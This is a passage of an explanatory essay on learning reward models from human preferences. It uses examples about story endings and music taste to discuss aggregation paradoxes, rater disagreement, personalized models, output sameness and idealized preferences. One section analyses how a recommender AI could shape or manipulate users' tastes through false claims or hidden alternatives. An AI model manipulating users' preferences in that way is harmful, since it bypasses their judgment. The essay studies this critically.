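With two endings, the majority's favorite gets the higher score, but adding a third can change that. Suppose ending C is a clumsier draft of the reconciliation, which everybody likes less than B. Of 100 new readers, 55 rank the endings A, B, C, and 45 rank them B, C, A.

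| Ending | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | | 22.5% |

Most readers prefer ending A to B, and most prefer it to C. Yet B gets the highest Bradley-Terry score if readers compare all the pairs equally often. The best-fitting scores are about 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. They imply that 63% of readers prefer B to A, but only 45% do.

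One score per ending can't reproduce the results of all three contests, so training finds a compromise. It adjusts the scores until each ending's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. B's predicted win rates are 63% against A and 82% against C, which average 72.5%, the same as its actual average. An ending with a higher average win rate therefore gets a higher score, even if it loses to the runner-up head-to-head.

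Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that this holds for any number of outputs if labels are unlimited, every pair is equally likely to come up and the model can give any output any score. Ranking by average win rate is a voting rule called the Borda count, in which each voter gives each candidate one point for every rival ranked below that candidate. Here B would get 55 + 90 = 145 points, A 110 and C 45.

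A magazine that can print only one ending could reasonably prefer B, because no reader ranks it last, whereas 45 rank A last. It is harder to defend making the choice between A and B depend on whether C is an option, since nobody would choose C.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that even with unlimited labels, the winner can depend on how often each alternative comes up for comparison. Suppose the developer draws endings at random, and a share c of the draws are C. B does 45 percentage points better than A against C, and A does 5 points better than B against the rest (counting an ending as winning half the time against itself). The two effects balance when 0.45c = 0.05(1 − c), which gives c = 0.1, so A gets the top score if c is lower and B does if it is higher. A writing model that produced many weak reconciliation scenes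 would therefore help a good reconciliation scene win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda's rule also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 55 readers who like A best all claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 45% and A would win with 55%. Paid raters rarely care which story wins, but voters in a fan community might.

Labels also leave out how much people care. The 300 readers who chose A might hate B, while the 700 barely mind either way. Shirali and colleagues proved that no method can reliably use anonymous comparisons to rank outputs by how much people like them on average. In one of their proofs, the people who care become rarer and their preferences stronger, while everyone else is indifferent. The average liking stays the same, but the labels get closer to coin flips.

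They also warn of "mediocrity promotion". In their example, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. On average, users like both long and short summaries more than medium ones, but medium summaries get the top score. They beat each alternative by only 50.3% to 49.7%, so the score gap is about 0.01, which would hardly change what a trained model writes. The direction of the effect is worrying, but this example doesn't show that the effect is large.

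### Noise, error and taste

Readers can disagree for at least three reasons. A reader might choose differently on another day, which is noise. She might have overlooked the line that makes the tears believable, which is an error. Or she might have noticed everything and still prefer the austere ending, which is a difference of taste. Hume discounted the verdicts of critics with a defect, but accepted that people of different ages and temperaments could differ without fault. A developer who agreed with him would average out the noise, try to correct the errors and leave the differences of taste alone.

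Ordinary labels don't show why readers disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that an even split between two endings can arise in several ways. All the readers might be choosing at random, half might firmly prefer each ending, or none might have a preference but the form might force them to pick one. If each label is anonymous and offers only two options, collecting more labels can't distinguish these cases.

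Two changes to the form would help. A "no preference" option measures indifference. Asking the same people twice measures how much of the disagreement lasts:

lasting disagreement = how often two different people disagree − how often one person disagrees with herself

In the original example, two readers drawn at random disagree 42% of the time. Suppose that readers who see the endings again a month later contradict their first choice 12% of the time. Then 30 of the 42 points come from lasting differences between readers, and 12 from noise or indifference. Saravanan and colleagues checked their results only on simulated data, and the formula assumes that people don't remember and repeat their first answer.

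Repeated labels still can't separate error from taste, because someone who always skims to the last paragraph will probably make the same choice next month. Saravanan and colleagues accept that lasting disagreement may not reflect a difference worth respecting. Hume would have wanted to know what the reader missed, which the reader's choices don't record.

The same choice can even be a matter of taste for one rater and an error for another. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, had 47 people rank sets of four faces, some by image quality and others by aesthetic preference. They told the participants that AI had generated all the faces, although half were real photographs. Both groups tended to rank the faces they found attractive higher, even when comparing two real photographs, but the tendency was stronger among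 those ranking by aesthetic preference.

Favoring an attractive face may be a matter of taste for that group, but it looks like a mistake for people asked about image quality, because a handsome subject doesn't make a photograph sharper. A reward model that receives only the rankings can't treat the two cases differently. When Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes one at a time, attractiveness was most strongly linked to the score in four of the five models they tested that were trained on human preferences.

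Developers often treat all disagreement as noise. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced most disagreements in the preference datasets they examined to causes such as unclear tasks and differences in answer style. Disagreement caused by an unclear task is neither noise nor a difference of taste, since two raters who read the instructions differently may be answering different questions.

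### Ways to keep the differences

Reward models tend to do worse where people disagree. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 people rate each of 750 answers to open-ended questions, and found that reward models' scores matched the average rating less closely for the answers the raters disagreed about most. Part of the drop may be statistical, because answers that people disagree about tend to have averages near the middle of the scale, which leaves less variation for a model to predict.

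Developers can keep information about disagreement in several ways. The last column of the table shows the result of each for the 750 warm and 250 austere readers, assuming the method works perfectly and the developer chooses the option it scores highest.

| Method | What it needs beyond ordinary labels | Readers who get their preferred ending |
|---|---|---|
| One score, with margins | An estimate of how close each vote would be | 700 |
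| A range of scores for each ending | Many comparisons with other endings | 700 |
| A model for each group | Several labels from each rater, and a way to place new users | 900 |
| A model for each user | Labels from every user | 1,000 |

**Margins.** A thousand labels on one pair show that the vote was 70 to 30. Many training pairs have only one label, so a narrow preference looks the same as a unanimous one. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had a language model cast ten simulated votes on each pair and turned the result into a margin m, which is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.4 for 7 to 3 and 0 for a tie. The training penalty became

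−ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

so training pushed the scores further apart when the simulated voters agreed.

To test this, three people estimated how ten people would vote on each of 150 pairs. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had more than one good answer, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On the other 44, it stayed at about 0.80. The gain is modest, and it depends on a language model's estimate of how people differ and three people's guesses about the same thing. Margins can stop a model from exaggerating a close vote, but everyone still gets ending B. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does not treat its fitted scale as a measure of rater noise, since disagreement can be legitimate.

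**A range of scores.** Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed predicting a whole distribution of reactions to each output. In one version, the model gives each ending an average score μ and a spread σ, and

P(B preferred to A) = Φ((μ(B) − μ(A))/√(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Comparisons with other endings help to estimate the spread. An ending that half the readers love and half hate will win about half its contests against strong and weak rivals alike, whereas a middling ending will beat the weak ones and lose to the strong ones.

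They tried the method on data in which some raters had picked the more helpful of two answers and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which was which. The text of the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in predicted scores when the model was trained only on helpfulness labels, 77% when it was trained only on harmlessness labels, and 53% when it was trained on both. The method had detected that something missing from the text was affecting the labels.

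The researchers then judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted scores. On prompts designed to elicit harm, an ordinary reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. Judging by the bottom 1%, with another version of the method, cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This caution makes sense when the worst outcome is dangerous. In fiction, it would favor stories that nobody hates over stories that some readers love and others hate. A wide spread of predicted scores also doesn't tell the developer which readers to give ending A.

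**A model for each group.** Marco and colleagues found two clusters of readers, one mostly ordinary readers and the other mostly experts, which suggests giving each cluster its own reward model. When the groups aren't known in advance, a developer can guess them, fit a model to each, move each rater to the model that best predicts their judgments, and repeat. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares the result to electing a committee instead of a single winner. Someone then has to decide which model to use for each user.

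Grouping raters requires several labels from each one, because a single label per rater is consistent with many different groupings. Shirali and colleagues found that even two labels per person can help a developer who has to keep a single model. The two labels give some information about how much people vary, which the developer can use to partly correct the model toward what people like on average.

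**A model for each user.** Most people supply too few labels to train a personal reward model from scratch. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), a paper on personalized reward models, used one dataset in which 1,287 users averaged six conversations each, and another in which only 40 people had labelled at least 50 pairs. Developers therefore usually start from what many users have in common and adjust it with a few examples from each new user.

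Many tests use simulated users, so it is hard to know how well this works for real people. Two of the three benchmarks in *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) construct users who care about different qualities in an answer, and the third simulates each user by combining existing reward models. Even with simulated users, adapting to 50 examples made two of the methods in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) worse. A real person's taste in stories may also depend on qualities that no existing reward model measures.

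Asking people what they like is cheaper, but they may leave out something important. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), the feature most strongly associated with people's ratings of AI answers was length, which the survey of their priorities hadn't covered.

A personal model also learns its user's mistakes. If a reader always skims, the model will learn to recommend stories that please her when she skims. That is right if the standard is what she actually likes, but not if it is what she would like after reading properly.

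### Do shared scores make outputs alike?

Training against one score can turn a 70% preference into a near-certainty, so it might make a model's stories more alike. If several companies used similar labels, their models might also come to resemble one another.

Jiang and colleagues found that language models often give similar answers to open-ended questions. They had 25 models answer 100 such questions 50 times each and measured the similarity of the answers on a scale with a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a question was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river, and a smaller cluster of answers was about weaving.

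In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 newer models and disputed the description. About 80% of the answers mentioned a river, but the rest used dozens of other images, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Of the 12 topics they tried, time also drew some of the least varied answers.

Their more serious objection is that the similarity scale rates two answers to the same question as similar even when their ideas differ, because the answers share a subject and often a format. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after allowing for shared subject and format. But neither team collected people's answers to the same questions, and people asked for a metaphor about time might also think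 of rivers. Schaeffer and colleagues could increase the measured variety just by changing the prompt.

Neither study shows that shared scores caused the sameness. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open, and models could also have learned the same habits from similar text. Comparing models before and after training gives better evidence of the cause. Marco and colleagues cite research by Lu and others in which training on human preferences lowered a measure of linguistic originality by about 30%. However, *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that later training made models' writing more predictable but barely changed how much they favored predictable writing as judges. A model's stories can therefore become more alike even if its taste as a judge doesn't shift toward predictable writing.

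The evidence about images is more direct. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had a language model rewrite 300 captions to request qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting, clashing colors or a gloomy mood. Image generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten caption. Given the rewritten caption and both pictures, HPSv3, a widely used reward model, chose the picture that fitted the caption better only 38% of the time. BLIP, which matches images to text and wasn't trained on preferences, chose it 96.5% of the time, so the requests weren't too hard to understand. Other reward models did much better than HPSv3, with PickScore reaching 85%.

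HPSv3's developers trained it only on image pairs where they were more than 95% confident that annotators agreed, and used only annotators whose choices matched professional artists' at least 80% of the time. These rules reduce noise, but they also remove the pairs most likely to record differences of taste. About 10,000 real paintings received an average score of 5.86 from HPSv3, which would have placed them tenth of 12 on a leaderboard of image generators. Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while polished AI images often score between 10 and 15.

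Training on such scores affected what the generators produced. Guo and colleagues compared the generator Flux Dev with DanceFlux, a version trained further, partly on scores from an earlier HPS model. DanceFlux drew happy faces on request but often failed to draw sad, angry or frightened ones. In about 64% of cases, the picture it made when asked for an unbeautiful one fitted that request no better than the picture it made from the ordinary caption.

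Guo and colleagues call this "aesthetic authoritarianism", which is a strong term for a default that most users may like. Their complaint is more convincing when a user has said exactly what she wants and the generator gives her what other people like instead. In their tests, a version of Flux that the company Krea had trained on its own team's taste followed requests for unbeautiful pictures better than the other Flux models did. It had also started from a less heavily trained model, so the team's taste may not be the reason. Google's Nano Banana followed such requests well and could still produce conventionally attractive pictures, so one generator can do both.

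## Moving actual judgments toward idealized ones

However a developer combines readers' labels, they record what the readers thought on one occasion. If the thousand readers of the sisters' story read both endings again a week later, perhaps only 400 would still prefer ending B, the tearful reconciliation, down from 700. A reward model fitted to the new labels would learn

r(B) − r(A) = ln(400/600) ≈ −0.41

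so ending A, which leaves the quarrel unresolved, would now rank first. Training a writing model on these scores would exaggerate the reversal. With the weight on the drift penalty at 0.1, the first labels led the model to write B about 4,800 times as often as A. The second set would lead it to write A about 58 times as often as B.

Noise can't explain the change. If readers were just inconsistent from week to week, about as many would switch to B as away from it, and B's total would stay near 700. Pooling the two sets of labels doesn't help either. B wins again, by 1,100 votes to 900, but the resulting gap of 0.20 doesn't describe either reading.

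### Which reading should count

Hume would have trusted the second reading, since he thought showy work pleases too much at first. But a reconciliation, like a joke, may lose its effect once the reader knows it is coming. Someone who will read the story only once has little reason to care that it is less effective the second time.

A developer could test these explanations by asking new readers to read both endings once, slowly, and then answer a few questions about the last page. If about 40% of them prefer B, the original readers probably hadn't paid attention. Sobel's argument that people want the real option, not a mistaken picture of it, then implies that the model should learn from the second reading. If about 70% of the careful readers prefer B, repetition probably caused the change, and the right labels depend on how people will use the story. A magazine should use judgments from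 the first reading, while the publisher of a picture book that parents will read aloud forty times should use those from the second or, preferably, a much later one.

### Better conditions for raters

Developers can also give raters more information, train them, reword the question or have them discuss the texts. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three such changes, using a simple computer game instead of art. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the use of people's preferences to train AI.)

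In the game, a delivery vehicle moves around a grid. Each move subtracts a point, each coin adds one, and reaching the destination adds 50. Raters learned these rules and then compared pairs of short drives. They could compare the points earned on each drive or how far each driver fell short of the best possible play. A driver who collects coins while heading away from the destination may earn more points but show worse judgment. An algorithm that learns from the comparisons has to assume that raters use a particular method, so the researchers tried to get raters to use that method.

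| Change | Raters per group | Moved answers toward counting points | Moved answers toward judging decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the relevant figure for each drive | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching raters to work it out | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it in one game, then testing in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Slightly | Too little to rule out chance |

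The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives asked which path had better immediate outcomes or reflected better decision-making. Rewording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked which path raters would prefer to start with. They wanted raters to consider where the vehicle ended up, but the question led them to judge the driver's decisions instead.

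The changes usually helped the algorithm learn scores that led to good driving. However, teaching raters to count points in the original game made their answers more predictable and the learned scores worse. Most of the groups were tiny, and the researchers suspect that people got tired from learning to judge decisions in one game and then having to learn another.

The wording of a question about the sisters' story would probably matter too. Readers could pick one ending when asked which they enjoyed more and another when asked which is better written, so a developer who writes the question is choosing the standard for judging the endings.

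Training raters is riskier for stories than for the game. The researchers had set the game's rules, so they could check whether the learned scores led to good driving. If a trainer teaches raters to value subtext, their labels will favor subtext, but the trainer has no comparable way to check whether this brings them closer to an ideal reader. Researchers also can't show raters the right figure for a story, because nobody knows it.

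Giving raters more information is easier to justify when it corrects an oversight, such as missing the line that makes the tears believable. But whoever chooses which line to point out also influences the verdict, so it would be fairer to collect remarks from many readers and show each rater as many remarks about A as about B. Discussion might also help raters notice such lines, although in the TASTE experiment, talking in pairs did not bring researchers' judgments closer to those of colleagues outside the pair.

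### Predicting a considered verdict

Careful readings are expensive, so a developer might pay for them on only a few hundred pairs of stories, then train a model to predict how careful reading would shift opinion on the rest. The same approach could in principle predict the effect of much larger changes, such as ten more years of reading.

The most ambitious plan of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed as the goal of a superintelligent AI. His starting point is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he doesn't know that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for A but his *volition* is for B. To find the volition of humanity, the AI would model people's minds and work roughly as follows:

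1. Predict what people would want if they knew more, as Fred would want box B.
2. Predict what they would want if they thought faster and better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might see a simpler way.
3. Take account of who they wish to be. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to become a person without hatred, the AI discounts his wish to kill.
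4. Let the imagined people develop together, because real people influence one another.
5. Look for wishes that agree. Strength and consistency matter as well as numbers, so a firm wish held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused one held by 60%.
6. Check whether people would want the AI to extrapolate their wishes in this way, and revise the procedure if they wouldn't.

The AI also estimates how much to trust each result. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for unpredictability, "muddle" for self-contradiction and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. As any of these increases, a recommendation to act weakens faster than a warning does. For example, if our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying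 the cheesecakes we have. When the results are too chaotic, it should stop or ask a programmer instead of guessing.

To judge a poem this way, the AI would need a model of each reader that could predict her response after she had learned and changed. It would also need evidence that such predictions come true. Predictions about small changes are easy to test, for example by explaining an archaic word and asking her to read the poem again. Testing a prediction about ten years of reading would require waiting ten years, or finding people who started out much like her and have already done the reading.

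Yudkowsky calls an extrapolation short if the person would readily agree with it once someone explained it. In his example, Fred wants a diamond but picks the wrong box, and he will agree to switch as soon as he hears where the diamond is. This distance is harder to measure for poems, because a reader can accept everything a critic says about a poem and still not like it. She has to reread it before anyone can tell whether she agrees.

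The procedure's caution is also better suited to preventing disasters than to recommending poems. People with very different ideals can agree that they don't want an AI to cover the solar system in paperclips. They might also agree to reject an ending to the sisters' story that is missing half its sentences, but the procedure would probably leave the choice between A and B open.

More extrapolation may make agreement less likely. *CEV*, an online comment, argues that people's ideals for themselves differ more than their everyday choices do, and that extrapolation should start from what humanity already agrees on. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to be chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether patterns in a mathematical grid game die out. The evidence about taste is less clear. The MFA writers agreed more than the general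 readers did, but people who had developed in different directions might not.

Yudkowsky warned people not to extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people predict badly and like to interfere in each other's lives. The warning also applies to developers of recommendation models, especially if they earn more when users take the recommendations.

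### An advisor for one person

A personal advisor doesn't need readers to agree with one another. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) describes an AI advisor with one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to be. Its advice is meant to bring the two closer together.

Ana, the waltz lover, might tell such an advisor in January that she wants to learn to love string quartets. By March she might be skipping every quartet and saying they don't interest her. An advisor that follows each change in her ideals will stop playing quartets as soon as listening becomes tedious, but one that holds her to what she said in January may go on playing them after she has sincerely changed her mind. Lang calls this dilemma the Anchoring Problem.

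The advisor may have misunderstood Ana in January, or her ideals may have changed since. Or she may still want to love quartets and be making excuses because it is hard. "I never wanted that" suggests a misunderstanding and "I no longer want that" suggests a change, but people can use either as an excuse. Lang proposes that the advisor and the user reason together. The advisor can challenge Ana but can't overrule her. It points out the inconsistency, gives its reasons and asks for hers, expecting a fuller explanation when a change is large and sudden.

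This works better for Lang's example of a lapsed vegetarian than for Ana. Enjoying meat isn't evidence that it is right to eat it, but Ana's boredom is evidence of how she experiences quartets, even if she also uses it as an excuse. She may also be unable to explain why a piece of music doesn't move her, so an agreed trial might work better than an argument. Lang notes that people's ideals include how they want to reach them, such as losing weight by Christmas through diet rather than by any means. Ana could ask the advisor to give her one quartet every Sunday until June and then accept whatever she says.

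People may also want an advisor who shares their concerns without always reaching the conclusion they expect. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with 121 adults in the United States and Britain (*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*). They measured each participant's values with a questionnaire and used the answers to assign advice from three AI advisors on eight everyday dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation. The table shows the advice on this dilemma for someone who values caring for friends above achievement, and how often participants chose each advisor across all eight dilemmas.

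| What the advisor matches | Advice | Reason | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | It shows competence and helps your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay home and prepare | Caring for a friend includes not overextending yourself | 40% |

The researchers then asked which advisor participants would use for new tasks, without showing them any new advice. The reasons-only advisor lost its lead, and preferences between it and the advisor that matched both shifted by 12.9 percentage points. Participants refused all three advisors 12% of the time when asking for advice, 27% when an advisor would draft a message, and 38% when it would act for them.

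We can't conclude from this study that people like advisors who share their values and challenge their decisions, because the researchers inferred each participant's favored decision from the questionnaire, and some participants may have wanted to stay home all along. The study also had no advisor that differed from participants on both the decision and the reasons, so we can't tell how much the shared reasons mattered to those who chose the reasons-only advisor. The dilemmas were moral and practical, not artistic.

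Still, the distinction is useful for taste. A reader who cares about the honest portrayal of families might trust a critic who shares that concern, even when the critic recommends an ending she wouldn't have picked. She might not want the same critic to choose all her books. A reward model that outputs one number could predict her choices well, but she would have no way to tell whether the number reflects her reasons.

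### When the recommender shapes the taste

All of these methods depend on people's reactions, which the system may have influenced. Suppose the thousand readers spend a year with a writing model that almost always ends its stories with a tearful reconciliation, and by the end 850 of them prefer ending B. The accuracy of a reward model that always picks B would rise from 70% to 85%, even though it had learned nothing.

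*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes governing this influence, since an AI that people use regularly can't avoid having some. The paper cites research in which people valued an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference had been weak. If this applies to stories, even choosing between two similar drafts could slightly change a rater's taste. The paper also cites an experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users and changed the emotions they expressed. The experiment shows that a feed can affect what people write, but not that it can change their taste in fiction.

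Standard reward modeling treats a person's preferences as fixed. Kanwal and Tran instead treat them as something the AI's actions can change:

(x, θ, b) at the next step ~ P(· | x, θ, b, a, m)

Here x is the state of the world, θ the person's preferences, b her beliefs, a the AI's action and m the way the AI presents her options. The formula means that all five affect what the world, her preferences and her beliefs will probably be like next.

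The AI should then try to improve Ana's well-being within five limits. It shouldn't set her momentary wants against her deeper commitments, leave her regretting how things went, shift her preferences too far or too fast, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The limit on shifting preferences has a formula:

Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

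Δ(t) is the distance at time t between the preferences Ana is expected to have with the AI and those she would have under some baseline, and B is the total influence allowed. We could measure her preferences by the share of evenings on which she would choose a quartet. If a service permanently raises that share from 10% to 30%, the distance is 20 points every month, or 240 over a year. If the service instead talks her into a craze that raises the share to 70% for one month, the total is 60. By this formula, a lasting acquired taste is four times as much influence as a brief manipulation, which seems backwards. A separate cap on Δ at each step would rule out the craze if the developer set it below 60 points.

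How much influence a system is judged to have also depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor instead of with no intervention. The system would then count as having little influence on Ana if a good tutor would have taken her equally far, but somebody has to decide what a good tutor would teach. The test for regret has a different weakness, because it relies on Ana's view at the end, when the system may have caused her approval. Kanwal and Tran accept that their framework doesn't settle which changes are improvements.

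### Learning to like something

Ana might come to love quartets because she has learned to follow four instruments at once, or because the service hid everything else and told her, falsely, that all intelligent people prefer quartets. She would say the same thing in both cases, so what she says can't show whether the service taught her or manipulated her.

If the AI taught the listener, she knew what it was trying to do and could have stopped, and she likes the music more because she hears more in it. Manipulation bypasses her judgment by giving her false beliefs, hiding its purpose or leaving out alternatives. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) makes a similar distinction between people who change their values after reconsidering what matters and people whose values drift under pressure or manipulation.

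Ana doesn't have to understand the value of quartets in advance. Lang uses the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, in which people pursue something for reasons they can't yet fully grasp. A beginner who agrees to a year of listening can know what she has agreed to and how to quit, even though she can't know exactly what she will gain.

Repetition is a hard case because people may need several hearings to make sense of a quartet, but repetition can also make them fond of a jingle. To tell which has happened to Ana, a developer could play her some quartets she has never heard. If she has learned to listen, she should be able to tell a lively one from a dull one, whereas someone who has merely become used to a recording may like only that recording. Another good sign would be that she still enjoyed the music after a month without recommendations and a frank explanation of how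 the service had chosen it. These tests assess the taste she ended up with, which can be good even if it started for a bad reason, just as people sometimes take up opera to impress someone and end up loving it.

### Aiming at something other than preferences

Since preferences can be inconsistent and easy to influence, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, would instead begin alignment with axioms, principles that people agree on in advance. They argue that people are better at stating such principles than at following them. For example, most people accept that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, but their choices often violate this rule. A system can enforce it by asking about the first two pairs and inferring the third.

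For stories, inferring one preference from two others could hide a real conflict. A reader might prefer ending A to B for its language, B to C for its plot, and C to A for its mood. If the reader compares A with B and then B with C, the system will infer that A is best. If the reader instead compares B with C and then C with A, it will infer that B is best. Even when preferences are transitive, that doesn't help to choose a winner, because ranking the endings A, B, C is exactly as consistent as ranking them C, B, A.

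Rodemann and colleagues also compared two ways of generating text from GPT-2 XL, an old language model. The first scored higher on a measure of resemblance to human writing, and the second on a formula that rewarded coherence and variety. Human evaluators chose the second method's text 66% of the time for coherence and 59% for fluency. This is a good reason not to equate quality with resemblance to human writing. But it is odd evidence against relying on observed preferences, because the researchers used people's preferences to show that the formula worked.

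Edelman and colleagues would represent people's values explicitly. They object that preferences mix values with impulses, addictions and social pressure, and leave out the reasons. They think plain written principles include some reasons but are too loose. An AI told to be helpful could give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the concepts, and could defend any of these as helpful. They therefore want "thick models of value", which specify what counts as a value and how values support one another. In one existing method, an AI interviews people about difficult choices and records what they pay attention to. Someone deciding how to answer a girl who is considering an abortion might pay attention to whether their words are kind, which is more informative than a political slogan.

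A model like this might record that a reader wants reconciliations to be earned, and then explain why ending B disappoints her. But Edelman and colleagues say a model of values should filter out tastes, along with fads and addictions. That makes sense for an AI that gives advice about abortion, but it would be disastrous for one that judges poems. Even if the model kept tastes, the articulability gap for stories suggests that explicit criteria would miss part of them. Edelman and colleagues also acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

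OpenAI sets a target for its models' judgment in its Model Spec, the public description of how they should behave. On October 29, 2026, it reorganized the Model Spec around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where instructions don't cover the situation. Within the boundaries that OpenAI sets, a model should help people pursue what matters to them, and it should ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest signal of what that is. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that conversations and memories also count as evidence of what a user wants.

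This gives the right result when a user knows what she wants. If she asks for an ending in which the sisters stay estranged, the model should write one, no matter how many other readers prefer a tearful one. It also lets Ana ask for help learning to like quartets, since she can give instructions about her future taste as well as tonight's music.

Judgment is hardest when the instruction is vague or conflicts with other evidence. Ana might ask for something new after months of skipping everything except waltzes, and the model would have to choose between her request and her listening history. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI also retired much of the Spec's detailed guidance on style. A user who asks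 only for "a good ending" leaves the choice to the model, which will probably rely on the taste it learned in training.
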